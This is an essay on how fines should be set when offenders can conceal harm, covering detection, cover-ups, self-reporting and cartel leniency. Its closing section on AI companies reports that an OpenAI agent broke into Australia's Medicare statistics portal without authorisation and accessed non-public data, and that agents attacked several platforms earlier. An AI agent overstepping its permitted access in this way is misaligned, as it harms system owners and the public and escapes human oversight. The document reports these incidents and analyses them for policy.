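With the original 25% chance of detection, the multiplier principle sets the fine at $40 million. But the offender responds by hiding, which lowers *p* to 7.9% and leaves a burden of only $5.3 million, about half the $10 million harm. Raising the burden to $10 million requires a fine of $121 million, a multiplier of about 12 instead of 4. The fine also has to grow faster than the harm. If the harm doubled to $20 million, the required fine would more than triple, to $441 million.

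The penalty needed for deterrence reaches its ceiling sooner when offenders can lower their chance of being caught. An offender that can pay $50 million seems to have enough money to be deterred if the probability of detection, *p*, stays at 25%, but it can't pay enough once it is able to hide.

A higher fine still deters more in this example. When the offender has chosen its best level of hiding, a little more hiding would cost as much as it saved, so a small rise in *F* increases the burden by *p* times the rise (the envelope theorem). But *p* falls as *F* rises, so each further increase adds less. With a fine of $400 million, another $1 million adds $25,000 to the burden, compared with $250,000 if the offender could not hide.

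### Resetting the fine to the latest detection rate

An enforcer that updates its estimate of *p* will notice that only 7.9% of offenders now pay. Dividing $10 million by 7.9% gives a new fine of $126 million, which happens to be about right. But offenders then hide more and *p* falls to 4.4%, so the next fine is $225 million, then $300 million and $346 million. The fine settles at $400 million, where *p* is 2.5% and the expected fine is $10 million, as the formula requires.

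With the $400 million fine, the offender's total burden is $19 million, including the $9 million it spends on hiding. That burden is too high because it stops a firm that would gain $18 million. With the $121 million fine, that firm goes ahead, and society is $3.5 million better off even after subtracting the $4.5 million the firm spends on hiding.

The mistake is to count only the money that the state collects. What should equal the harm is *e* + *pF*, so the right fine is

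*F* = (*h* − *e*)/*p*.

An enforcer that could see both *p* and what offenders spend on hiding would quickly reach the right fine, moving from $40 million to $99 million, then $120 million, then $121 million. In practice offenders don't report that spending, so the enforcer sees *p* at best and will tend to set the fine too high.

### When hiding is more effective

The result depends heavily on how fast *p* falls with spending. Suppose instead that *p* = 0.25 exp(−*e*), so that every $1 million spent on hiding cuts the remaining chance of being caught by 63%. The offender then does best by hiding until *pF* = 1, which brings its expected fine back down to $1 million however high the fine goes.

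The burden still rises with the fine, because hiding costs money, but very slowly. In millions of dollars, it equals 1 + ln(*F*/4), so a tenfold increase in the fine adds $2.3 million. A $10 million burden requires a fine of about $32 billion, which roughly one offender in 32,000 would pay. An enforcer that kept resetting the fine to *h*/*p* would multiply it by ten each time and never reach a stable level.

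Sometimes an offender can pay a fixed sum, *k*, to make the harm untraceable. Suppose *k* is $4 million and the chance of detection is otherwise 25%. If the fine is more than $16 million, the expected fine exceeds $4 million, so the offender pays *k* instead. The offender's cost then stays at $4 million however high the fine is.

| Fine | Burden if *p* = 0.25/(1 + *e*) | Burden if *p* = 0.25 exp(−*e*) | Burden if $4m makes the harm untraceable |
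|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $5.3m | $3.3m | $4m |
| $121m | $10m | $4.4m | $4m |
| $400m | $19m | $5.6m | $4m |
| $4bn | $62m | $7.9m | $4m |
| $32.4bn | $179m | $10m | $4m |

In the last column, a fine just under $16 million would be better than a higher one. It burdens offenders almost as much, but the money goes to the state and a quarter of offenders still get caught. With a higher fine, the state catches nobody, and its records look the same as if the fine had stopped every offence.

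In *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud*, Baha (2022) studies a version of this case over time. A fraudster can secretly develop a technology that makes fraud undetectable, and an inspector can invest in research to catch up. High fines or heavy monitoring push the fraudster to develop the technology, which starts an arms race and can increase the average amount of fraud.

The column that best fits a real offence probably depends on where the evidence is. When evidence is spread among many employees, customers and bank records, each further piece is harder to remove, so hiding it has diminishing returns. A single deletion may be enough if all the evidence is in one file that the offender controls.

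### The waste from hiding

Becker argued for very high fines on the assumption that a fine is a costless transfer. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that this assumption fails when offenders can hide. A higher fine makes them spend real resources on hiding, so the best fine may be below the maximum.

How much this matters depends on how many people offend anyway. The table uses the first example, in which *p* = 0.25/(1 + *e*), with gains assumed to be spread evenly from zero to some limit. It shows gains minus both harm and spending on hiding, averaged over everyone who could commit the act.

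| Fine | Gains range up to $15m | Gains range up to $40m |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.5m | $10.0m |
| $4m | −$1.9m | $10.2m |
| $121m | −$0.7m | $7.9m |
| $400m | 0 | $5.5m |

If no one would gain more than $15 million, a fine of $256 million or more deters everybody, so nobody spends money on hiding. The highest fine is then as good as any. If gains range up to $40 million, most people offend even when the fine is $121 million, and each offender spends $4.5 million on hiding. That fine makes the burden equal the harm, but it is worse than no fine. The best fine is $4 million, the largest at which nobody hides.

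That last result depends on counting the offenders' gains in full. If the gains didn't count, the best policy would be to deter everyone, which would take a fine of about $1.7 billion.

Malik also found that the cost of hiding is a reason to treat offenders differently where society doesn't want to stop every offence. Sanchirico explains the extreme case, in which a court can see what each offender gained. The court could then apply the fault rule described earlier. The people who still committed the act would owe nothing, so they would have no reason to hide. But Sanchirico points out that offenders would then try to hide that their gain was smaller than the harm.

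### When the highest fine is still best

Whether hiding spoils Becker's case for high fines and light policing depends on how hiding and policing interact.

In the first example, hiding divides the chance of detection that policing provides. Suppose the state cuts policing so that an offender who doesn't hide has a 12.5% chance of paying, and doubles the fine from $121 million to $242 million. The chance times the fine hasn't changed, so the offender still spends $4.5 million on hiding and bears a burden of $10 million. Becker's argument therefore still holds, because the state saves on policing and nobody hides more than before.

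Malik assumed that policing doesn't change how much a given amount of spending on hiding lowers *p*. If spending $1 million lowers *p* by three percentage points when *p* starts at 25%, it does the same when *p* starts at 12.5%. Under this assumption, spending on hiding depends only on the fine, so doubling the fine increases this wasteful spending even if the state halves its policing.

*Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) extends Malik's model to cases in which hiding achieves more when policing is heavier. A higher fine then encourages offenders to hide, but the lighter policing that goes with it discourages hiding. If hiding responds more to how often offenders are punished than to how severely, the maximum fine is always best.

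*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) models a regulator inspecting firms that can hide violations. In this model, the best fine is always the maximum for surprise inspections but may be lower for announced ones.

Prison is another exception. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, concludes that if prison is the only punishment, the term should be as long as possible even though offenders can hide. Prison is expensive for society, and an offender who pays to avoid it spares society that expense.

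A simpler way to justify the maximum fine is to ignore what offenders spend on avoiding detection. Friehe and Miceli show that a government that cares only about the harm and its own enforcement budget should set the highest fine it can. Ignoring offenders' spending may be reasonable for a gang of burglars, but it is less reasonable for a company, where the money would otherwise have gone to employees, customers or shareholders.

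### How tougher penalties can lead to more offences

Langlais reports that tougher policy can reduce arrests even as offences increase. The first example, with gains of up to $40 million, also shows a drop in arrests. Raising the fine from $40 million to $121 million cuts offences by 13% but halves the number of offenders who pay. An official who judged the policy by arrests would greatly overestimate its effect on offences.

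If enforcement stays the same, a higher fine always increases the burden on offenders, so it cannot raise the number of offences by itself. In Friehe and Miceli's model, the enforcer chooses its effort at the same time as offenders choose how much to hide. When offenders hide more, an extra inspector may catch fewer of them, so the enforcer may decide that inspectors are no longer worth the money. Crime can rise with the fine in this model only if the enforcer cuts back in this way.

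Higher fines can also lead enforcers to monitor less strictly, even when offenders do nothing to hide. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) models an inspector whose superiors see only how many offenders the inspector catches. Lax monitoring of many offenders can produce the same count as strict monitoring of few, and it is less work. A higher fine reduces the number of offenders at any given level of monitoring, so rewards based on the count can no longer induce monitoring as strict as they could under a lower fine. This can outweigh the direct effect of the fine and reduce deterrence.

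Offences can also rise when one offender decides how many to commit. Suppose a firm would gain $5 million by dumping one load of waste and $0.5 million by dumping each of three others. It has a 25% chance of paying the fine for each load it dumps, unless it spends $4 million to make all its dumping untraceable.

| | Profit from dumping one load openly | Profit from dumping four loads in secret | Loads dumped |
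|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $8m per load | $3m | $2.5m | 1 |
| Fine of $16m per load | $1m | $2.5m | 4 |

Doubling the fine cuts the firm's profit from $3 million to $2.5 million. But once the firm has paid to hide, it can dump each further load without risk, so it dumps all four. In *Deterrence and avoidance*, Nussim and Tabbach (2009) conclude more generally that more punishment or enforcement can increase crime when offenders can hide. They recommend making lawful alternatives more attractive, because that reduces both crime and hiding. In this example, a subsidy for proper waste disposal would have this effect.

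To avoid detection, cartel members use private email accounts and unregistered phones, keep secretaries out of the arrangements and meet abroad, often in Switzerland for European cartels, according to *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy, Olsen and colleagues, 2013). In the paper's model, a cartel chooses its overcharge (how far its price exceeds the competitive price) and how much to spend on hiding. Any member can inform on the others in exchange for a reduced fine.

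To survive, a cartel has to make staying worth more to each member than informing. A higher fine for cartels that get caught makes staying less attractive, so the cartel hides better to keep its members willing to stay. The lower chance of detection makes it more likely to keep the profit from a higher price, so it raises the price.

This holds when the main limit on the cartel is the threat that a member will inform. If members can't get a reduced fine for informing, the main threat is that one of them will undercut the agreed price. The temptation to undercut grows with the overcharge, so a higher fine forces the cartel to charge less. The effect is also less likely if members keep their illegal profits after detection.

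The form of the fine also matters. Adding the same amount to every cartel's fine can raise overcharges, while making the fine climb more steeply with the overcharge lowers them. Jensen and colleagues worry that fines have mostly gone up in the way that can raise overcharges, since American guidelines start from 20% of the sales affected and the European Union caps fines at 10% of a company's turnover. A fine of *h*/*p* rises with the harm, so a larger multiplier makes the fine both higher and steeper, and their model gives no clear prediction of the effect on overcharges. They offer no data on how overcharges have responded to higher fines.

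### Punishing the cover-up

The law can also punish concealment, as it does with perjury and obstruction of justice. Sanchirico argues that this works less well than punishing ordinary offences, because an offender can also hide the concealment. For example, Morgan Stanley, an investment bank facing a fraud suit, failed to produce emails that a court had ordered it to hand over. When the court ordered it to produce documents about that failure, the bank withheld those too.

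Suppose the fine for any kind of concealment is $400,000. An offender who has covered up a crime considers spending another $1,000 to hide the cover-up. This would lower the chance of being fined for the cover-up by two percentage points, but add a one-point chance of being fined for the extra hiding. Expected fines would therefore fall by one percent of $400,000, or $4,000. If the legislature raises the fine to $1 million, the reduction grows to $10,000, which makes hiding the cover-up more attractive. Sanchirico expects extra hiding to reduce expected fines in most cases, because otherwise offenders wouldn't have hidden as much as they already have.

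In theory the law could fix this by punishing each further layer more severely, say $400,000 for the cover-up, $1 million for hiding the cover-up and $1.6 million for hiding that second layer. But courts can hardly tell the layers apart, and actual penalties add less for each further layer. When Sanchirico wrote, American federal guidelines suggested about 18 months in prison for obstruction by someone with no criminal record. Obstructing the investigation of that obstruction added six months, and further layers in effect added nothing. A 2002 law passed after a wave of corporate scandals had led to increases of five months in the first figure and only one month in the second.

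Sanchirico qualifies the argument by noting that punishing cover-ups also deters some people from attempting one. Those people have no cover-up to hide, so the total amount of hiding may rise or fall. Punishing cover-ups also always helps deter the original offence, because it makes that offence more expensive to get away with. This extra deterrence is limited, because the offender can always choose not to hide. In the first example, with a fine of $40 million, an offender that doesn't hide faces an expected fine of $10 million. This equals the harm, so a law that stopped all hiding would make the original formula correct again.

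We can use the same example to test how serious the regress is. With a $40 million fine, hiding cuts the offender's burden from $10 million to $5.3 million, saving $4.7 million. A separate penalty for hiding will therefore stop it if its expected cost exceeds $4.7 million. Suppose investigators discover one cover-up in ten if the offender does nothing to disguise it.

| How the offender can hide the cover-up | Penalty needed to stop the cover-up |
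|---|---|
| It cannot | $47m |
| Spending *y* lowers the 10% to 0.1/(1 + *y*) | $81m |
| Spending *y* lowers the 10% to 0.1 exp(−*y*) | $395m |
| Less than $4.7m makes the cover-up untraceable | None is enough |

So the regress makes cover-ups harder to punish, but not always impossible. That depends on how easily the offender can hide the cover-up itself. Like Cooter's "sanctions", these penalties only need to be large enough to deter, because society has no reason to allow any concealment. The main risk of setting them too high is to people who threw away documents innocently.

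Courts can also respond to concealment by making the original case easier to win. In the Morgan Stanley case, the judge first made the bank prove that it had not assisted the fraud, and later told the jury to treat its assistance as established. Sanchirico objects that a higher chance of a penalty is always milder than the penalty itself, so hiding remains worthwhile. That is true in the example, but the measures still raise the offender's burden substantially. If an offender caught hiding automatically pays the $40 million fine, and investigators discover one cover-up in ten, the burden rises from $5.3 million to $9 million. If the offender can hide the cover-up as in the second row of the table, the burden is still about $8.2 million.

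Sanchirico would keep penalties for concealment but rely more on rules of evidence that make each dollar spent on hiding achieve less. Investigators can question witnesses without letting them consult notes, which makes an invented story harder to keep straight. They can also offer deals that tempt employees to secretly keep copies of documents their bosses want destroyed.

Making hiding more expensive can backfire by increasing the total amount offenders spend on it. If the price of hiding doubles in the example with the $40 million fine, the offender buys less of it but spends $2.5 million instead of $2.2 million. Even so, *p* rises from 7.9% to 11.2%, and the burden rises from $5.3 million to $6.9 million.

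A tax that doubled the price would have the same effect on the offender, but half of the $2.5 million would go to the state, so the waste would fall. *Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim, 2011) favours measures like this, which raise the cost of hiding in advance, over punishing it afterwards. Nobody can tax shredding directly, but the paper suggests that making lawyers and accountants liable for helping would work similarly. They would charge more to cover the risk, and the offender would pay that price whether or not anyone discovered the cover-up.

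### Evidence on concealment

There is plenty of evidence that companies spend money to avoid detection. After Arthur Andersen learned that the federal securities regulator was looking into Enron, its staff deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files. According to the government's brief in the case, this was at least three times the usual rate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the jury instructions were too broad. The chip maker Rambus allegedly held a yearly "shred day". In a 1982 survey about compliance with antitrust law, more than half of the respondents said they often or always came across policies that reduce historical records.

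Sanchirico also compares the number of enforcement staff with the number of defence lawyers. The securities regulator had about 4,000 full-time positions, 1,000 of them in enforcement, while one association of criminal defence lawyers had 12,500 members. The association told the Supreme Court that deflecting potential investigations was part of a lawyer's traditional role. The staffing comparison is very loose, since most of those lawyers were not working on securities cases and much of what they do protects innocent people.

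None of these figures measures how much more offenders hide when the penalty goes up, which is the main thing an enforcer would need to know. Andersen's staff stepped up their deletions because an investigation had become likely rather than in response to a higher fine.

Laboratory experiments can vary the penalty directly. Bayer and Sutter (2009), in *The excess burden of tax evasion*, had participants spend money on concealing or detecting tax evasion. The amount wasted rose with the tax rate but did not depend on the penalty for evasion. This counts against the simple model, in which a higher penalty always leads to more hiding. It fits better with Friehe and Miceli's model, in which the enforcer also reacts to the penalty and a higher penalty can increase or reduce hiding.

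In an experiment by Friehe and a co-author, participants could hide their unkind intentions from the people those intentions affected. Many tried to, and they seemed to weigh the lighter punishment they could expect if the cover-up worked against the heavier one if it failed. The people affected punished hiding as a wrong in itself. This contrasts with the earlier finding that people don't raise penalties just because an offence is hard to detect, and it suggests that juries may accept a larger penalty more readily when the offender deliberately made detection difficult.

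## Raising detection instead of the penalty

An enforcer can also increase the expected penalty by raising *p*, and it can save money on enforcement by letting offenders turn themselves in. Suppose a firm has done $10 million of harm and faces a 25% chance of a $40 million fine, so its expected fine is $10 million. If the state lets firms that report their own harm pay $9.9 million instead, this firm does better by reporting.

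Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that offering a lower penalty, *r*, to firms that report themselves need hardly change deterrence. A risk-neutral firm reports when *r* is no more than *pF*, the expected penalty for not reporting, and does the harm only if its gain exceeds the smaller of the two. If the state sets *r* at or just below *pF*, almost the same firms do the harm as before.

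Self-reporting saves the state money because it only has to examine firms that report nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, 200 of them cause the harm, and an examination costs $100,000. With a 25% chance of examination and no self-reporting, the state examines 250 firms for $25 million. If the 200 offenders report, it examines a quarter of the other 800, for $20 million. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, since they pay a fixed sum instead of risking a larger one.

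The state still has to carry out those 200 examinations, even though every offender in the model reports, so the examinations find only innocent firms. A government looking for savings might cut them, and firms would then have no reason to report.

### Who should pay the multiplied penalty

When the fine for silence is *h*/*p*, a firm that stays silent expects to pay *p* times *h*/*p*, or *h*. A firm that discloses its harm should therefore pay *h*, and the multiplier should apply only to harm that a firm conceals. If the harm is $10 million and the chance of detection is one in four, a court that charged $40 million for disclosed harm would give firms a reason to stay silent, because silence would cost them only $10 million on average.

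Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts for reporting are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below 100%. The discount should shrink as evidence builds up. With a $40 million fine, a firm that confesses should pay just under $4 million if investigators have a 10% chance of proving the case, and just under $24 million if that chance has risen to 60%.

A firm might report a small harm to distract attention from a large one, so the state has to check some reports too. Suppose a firm pays $10 million for reporting a large leak and $4 million for reporting a small one, and the most it can pay in total is $40 million. Under the model's formula, the state examines a quarter of the firms that report nothing and a sixth of those that report a small leak. A firm that reports a large leak as a small one pays $4 million and has a one-in-six chance of paying another $36 million.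 Its expected payment is $10 million, the same as for an honest report, so it gains nothing by lying.

Offenders that can hide will report only if the charge for reporting is low enough or the fine for being caught is large enough. In the earlier example in which hiding had diminishing returns, a $40 million fine left the offender with a burden, counting both the expected fine and spending on hiding, of only $5.3 million, so it would refuse to report for $9.9 million. With a $121 million fine, its burden is $10 million, so it will report for slightly less and has no reason to spend $4.5 million on hiding. That spending made the $121 million fine worse than no fine when gains ranged up to $40 million. If firms can report for $10 million, the same fine gives an average net gain of about $11.3 million per firm, compared with $10 million with no fine, leaving aside the cost of enforcement.

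### Limits of self-reporting

Self-reporting depends on the threat of a penalty for staying silent, so a penalty ceiling limits it too. If the law caps the fine at $20 million and *p* is 25%, a firm will pay at most $5 million to report, half the harm it caused. To charge the full $10 million, the state would have to raise *p* to 50%, which is the lowest workable probability, *h*/*F*max, from the discussion of ceilings.

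The threat of prison can help. If a silent offender also risks a prison term that it would dislike as much as losing another $20 million, the total threat is equivalent to losing $40 million, and the offender will again pay up to $10 million to report. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of prison deters offenders without society having to imprison those who report.

Offenders also differ in how likely they are to get caught. Suppose half of firms have a 45% chance of paying the $40 million fine and half have a 5% chance. If reporting costs $9.9 million, the first group reports, because staying silent would cost $18 million on average. The second group stays silent, because that costs only $2 million on average. The state then hears mostly from firms it had a good chance of catching anyway.

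Some firms don't report because they don't know they have done anything wrong. For example, a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A discount for reporting gives it little reason to find out, since it expects to pay about $10 million whether it looks or not.

In some cases self-reporting saves very little. A police force needs about as many officers on the road even if some drivers admit to speeding. The state also has to process a payment from every offender who reports, including those who would have escaped. In the example with $100,000 examinations, each report saves $25,000 in examination costs but adds a 75% chance that the state processes a payment it otherwise wouldn't have. Self-reporting therefore saves money only if processing a payment costs less than about $33,000. Self-reporting saves much more when the police know that a crime has happened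 but not who did it, because a confession ends the search.

### Confessions by cartel members

Competition authorities use self-reporting heavily, through leniency programmes that reduce or cancel the fine for cartel members who confess. The United States strengthened its programme in 1993, and the European Union introduced one in 1996.

A cartel member that confesses also exposes the others, so the authority can offer it more leniency than it could offer a lone offender. Suppose each of four members faces a 25% chance of a $40 million fine. If all stay silent, each expects to pay $10 million. If one confesses and pays nothing while the other three pay in full, the average is $30 million. Full immunity for the first to confess therefore raises the total the cartel can expect to pay, and each member has to worry that another will confess first.

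Leniency can also backfire. In a 2003 model of these programmes, the economists Motta and Polo found that reduced fines can encourage collusion by making it cheaper on average. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that firms selling several products may form "sacrificial cartels", confessing to fixing the price of a less valuable product to reduce convictions over a more valuable one.

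Since a rise in cases can mean more detection or more collusion, the number of cases alone can't show whether leniency works. Researchers therefore look at how the number changes over time. If a programme is effective, discoveries should rise sharply at first as existing cartels break down, then fall as firms form fewer new ones.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used 20 years of American indictments to test whether leniency improves detection and deterrence, and concluded that the evidence is consistent with both. Discoveries peaked after the new leniency programme began and then fell back. The fall could mean that fewer cartels were forming, but it could also mean that cartels had learned to stop their members from confessing. Levenstein and Suslow found that the stronger American programme had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up, though they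 found some association with fewer new cartels.

Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability and Prosecution*, had a better comparison group because some of the cartels they studied had no access to a leniency programme. Their 243 cases were made up of 151 from the European Commission and 92 from Spain, which introduced leniency for purely national cartels only in 2008.

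Borrell and colleagues found that the average lifespan of detected cartels roughly doubled at first and later fell by about 57%. This fits a theory by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, in which better detection makes the weakest cartels collapse at once. The authorities then discover the sturdier, longer-lived ones, and later cartels don't last as long. The evidence is fairly strong for cartels that the authorities caught, but Borrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether leniency makes the undetected ones more stable.

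Confessions have become less common since then. Leniency applications in member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta's paper for the organisation, *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). Across the jurisdictions the OECD tracks, applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the highest number since 2016 (OECD, 2025).

Fewer applications could mean fewer cartels are left to confess, but Lapenta considers this too optimistic, because studies suggest that the share of undetected cartels has stayed high. Authorities may have come to rely too much on confessions. Between 2006 and 2017, nearly all the European Commission's cartel investigations began with an application for immunity. If an authority stops looking for cartels itself, members face less risk in staying silent, so fewer confess.

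Another possible reason is that customers can sue a cartel member that has confessed, which adds damages to the cost of reporting. If a firm would pay up to $10 million to report and expects to owe its customers $6 million as a result, the authority can charge it at most $4 million.

Most cartel confessions seem to depend on detection by other means. Marx and colleagues estimate that 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the US Department of Justice came after it had opened an investigation. Australia's competition authority argues in the OECD's *Alternatives to Leniency Programmes* (2023) that searching for cartels gives firms another reason to come forward.

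### Paying people who know

A reward gives employees and others with inside knowledge a reason to report what the firm would keep quiet. In the United States, people whose information leads to securities penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

Suppose five employees know about a firm's $10 million harm, and a reward gives each a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If every report leads to the fine, *p* rises from 25% to 56%. The multiplier then falls from 4 to 1.8, and the fine can fall from $40 million to $18 million.

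The firm may respond by telling fewer people, threatening those who know or paying them to stay quiet. With a $40 million fine and a 10% reward, each of the five could collect $4 million by reporting first, so the firm might have to pay $20 million, twice the harm, to keep them all quiet.

A reward that grows with the fine also gives employees a reason to wait while the harm gets worse, unless the law reduces the reward when they delay reporting. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if anyone can claim a reward, too many people may spend time hunting for violators, much as too many boats may fish the same waters. Rewards for employees avoid most of this waste because employees already have the information.

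There is little evidence on how much rewards raise *p*. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard information about an undetected cartel. In a 2012 laboratory experiment, Maria Bigoni and co-authors found that such rewards worked when fines on the other cartel members funded them, but the experiment can't show how often real employees would risk their careers to report a cartel.

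### Evidence outside the offender's control

The state can also gather evidence without relying on anyone to come forward. Each method affects different steps between the harm and the penalty, and offenders can respond to each differently.

| Measure | Steps it makes more likely | How an offender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | Noticing the harm and recognising it | Move the harmful work elsewhere, or bribe the inspector |
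| Compulsory records | Tracing the harm and proving the case | Leave things out or falsify them |
| Presumptions against missing records | Proving the case | Produce convincing false records |

Improving the weakest step in enforcement usually helps most. Suppose people notice 90% of leaks, investigators trace 10% of those to a firm, and 80% of the traced cases end in payment. Then *p*, the probability that a firm pays for a leak, is 7.2%. Records that let investigators trace 20% would double *p*, while noticing every leak would raise it only to 8%.

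Inspections are particularly valuable if the offender can't influence them. The state can choose sites by lottery, send inspectors unannounced and pay them itself. Suppose random inspections provide 10 of the 25 percentage points of detection probability in the earlier hiding examples, and that hiding can't reduce those 10. The table shows the fine needed to impose a $10 million burden on the offender, equal to the harm.

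| How hiding works | Offender can reduce all 25 points | Offender can reduce only 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.25/(1 + *e*) before the change | $121m | $53m |
| *p* = 0.25 exp(−*e*) before the change | $32.4bn | $67m |
| $4m makes the harm untraceable | None is enough | $60m |

An offender that doesn't hide has a 25% chance of detection in both columns. But when hiding can't remove 10 of those percentage points, the fine falls from an impossibly large amount to one that many companies could pay. An enforcer facing offenders that hide well should therefore care less about the average detection rate than about how much of it hiding can remove.

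Compulsory records can also put part of *p* beyond the offender's control, if someone independent of the offender holds a copy. A firm can easily delete a log that only it holds. The law can also require firms to report certain events and separately penalize failure to report. For example, people who fail to report a release of hazardous substances can face fines or prison under American law, and some recent AI laws require companies to report serious incidents.

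A court can presume that missing records would have proved the case against the party that should have kept them. In the earlier leak example where *p* was 10%, only 40% of traced cases ended in payment. A presumption that raised that figure to 80% would double *p* without any extra inspections. It would not help with leaks that nobody noticed, because there would be no case to apply it to.

The presumption also has to be at least as bad for the firm as the truth. If the records show $10 million of harm and the court would presume only $5 million, the firm is better off deleting them. A harsh presumption will sometimes penalise a firm that lost its records by accident, so it works best for records that are cheap to keep safe.

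### What another point of detection is worth

For a risk-neutral offender that doesn't try to hide its violation, raising *p* by one percentage point adds *F*/100 to the expected penalty. With a 25% chance of a $40 million fine, the extra point adds $400,000, the same as raising the fine by 4%. If *p* is only 2%, an extra point adds as much as raising the fine by 50%.

In the example with 1,000 firms and $100,000 examinations, raising *p* by one percentage point requires ten more examinations, which cost $1 million. Raising the fine costs the state much less, which is why Becker favoured high fines.

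The comparison changes once the fine reaches its ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is $20 million, each violation does $10 million of harm, *p* is 25%, and the firms' gains are spread evenly from zero to $40 million. Raising *p* by one percentage point raises the expected fine from $5 million to $5.2 million and deters the five firms whose gains lie between those figures. Each would have gained about $5.1 million, so deterring all five saves society about $24.5 million, while the extra examinations cost $1 million.

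The state should keep adding examinations until raising *p* by another percentage point would save no more than it costs, which happens here when *p* is about 49%. Without self-reporting, no examinations would be worth making if each cost more than $5 million. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting always makes some enforcement worthwhile, because the state doesn't examine firms that report.

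A higher penalty is still the better choice when offenders can pay it, know it exists and cannot easily hide, and when courts rarely penalise innocent people. It has a further advantage when the only way to raise *p* is to search many innocent people, because it spares them the burden of those searches.

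## AI companies and harms that are hard to trace

A company that builds AI systems is close to the calculating party that the multiplier principle assumes. It has lawyers and accountants who can work out an expected penalty, and it can change its products in response. The difficulty is with *p*, the probability of detection, because many victims of harms by AI systems don't know that anything happened or can't show who was responsible.

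### Where AI harms escape punishment

Some losses are too small for individual victims to sue over. Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers a million people towards sellers that pay its developer a commission, and each buyer overpays by $3. The total harm is $3 million, but few buyers will notice their loss. Multiplying damages wouldn't make a lawsuit worthwhile, since even 100 times the loss is $300, less than a lawyer would charge. Lawyers can instead combine the claims in a class action, or a regulator that tests the assistant can seek one fine for all the harm.

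Other harms look like bad luck or human error. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 1,000 tumours in every 10,000, and an AI tool with a subtle fault raises the number to 1,200. The tool is responsible for 200 of the missed tumours, but no patient can tell whether theirs is one of them, only that there is a one-in-six chance. Civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 1,200 would lose, even if everyone accepted the statistics. *p* is then zero, and there are no damages to multiply. If a court instead let each patient collect a sixth of their loss, the developer would pay the right amount, equal to the harm from 200 missed tumours.

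Even when a harm is obvious, it may be unclear whether the developer of the AI system, the business that deployed it or the person using it should pay. Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) sends a client's money to a fraudster. The developer can blame the firm for giving the agent access to the account, and the firm can blame the model.

Splitting damages between the developer and the business using its model weakens each company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a $6,000 precaution by the developer would prevent $10,000 of harm on average. If the developer pays only half the damages, the precaution saves it just $5,000, so it skips the precaution. A 50% chance of paying the full damages would have the same effect. Because the two companies together still bear the whole harm, they could agree to share the cost of the precaution, but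 such an agreement is harder to arrange when thousands of businesses use the same model.

Criminal law adds another obstacle because many offences require intent. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit" for offences such as unauthorised access to data. An agent has no legal personality, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company behind it had the required intent or knowledge, even if nobody there foresaw what the agent did. Civil law is more flexible. For example, a California statute has barred defendants since January 2026 from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

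Harms that appear only in a company's own logs are the hardest to punish. Suppose a company finds half of its agents' break-ins when it reviews the logs and discloses 40% of those to the victims, and a quarter of the disclosed cases end in a penalty. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, and the multiplier should be 20. The company controls the first two figures and can lower them by reading fewer logs or telling fewer victims.

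### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

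The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. The government also said the agent had accessed no personal information. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive" and that it has since become public. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other systems.

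OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it during a review of billions of agent runs, which OpenAI began after its agents attacked several platforms in July. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

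No Australian agency had detected the break-in. If the more conspicuous July attacks had not prompted the review, the breach might never have been discovered. Tracing it was easy once OpenAI looked, because the evidence was in the company's own records, but an investigator with access only to the server might have struggled.

OpenAI has apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company now reported such incidents immediately and would intervene at once if it found agents capable of unauthorised actions, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's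 breach* (2026).

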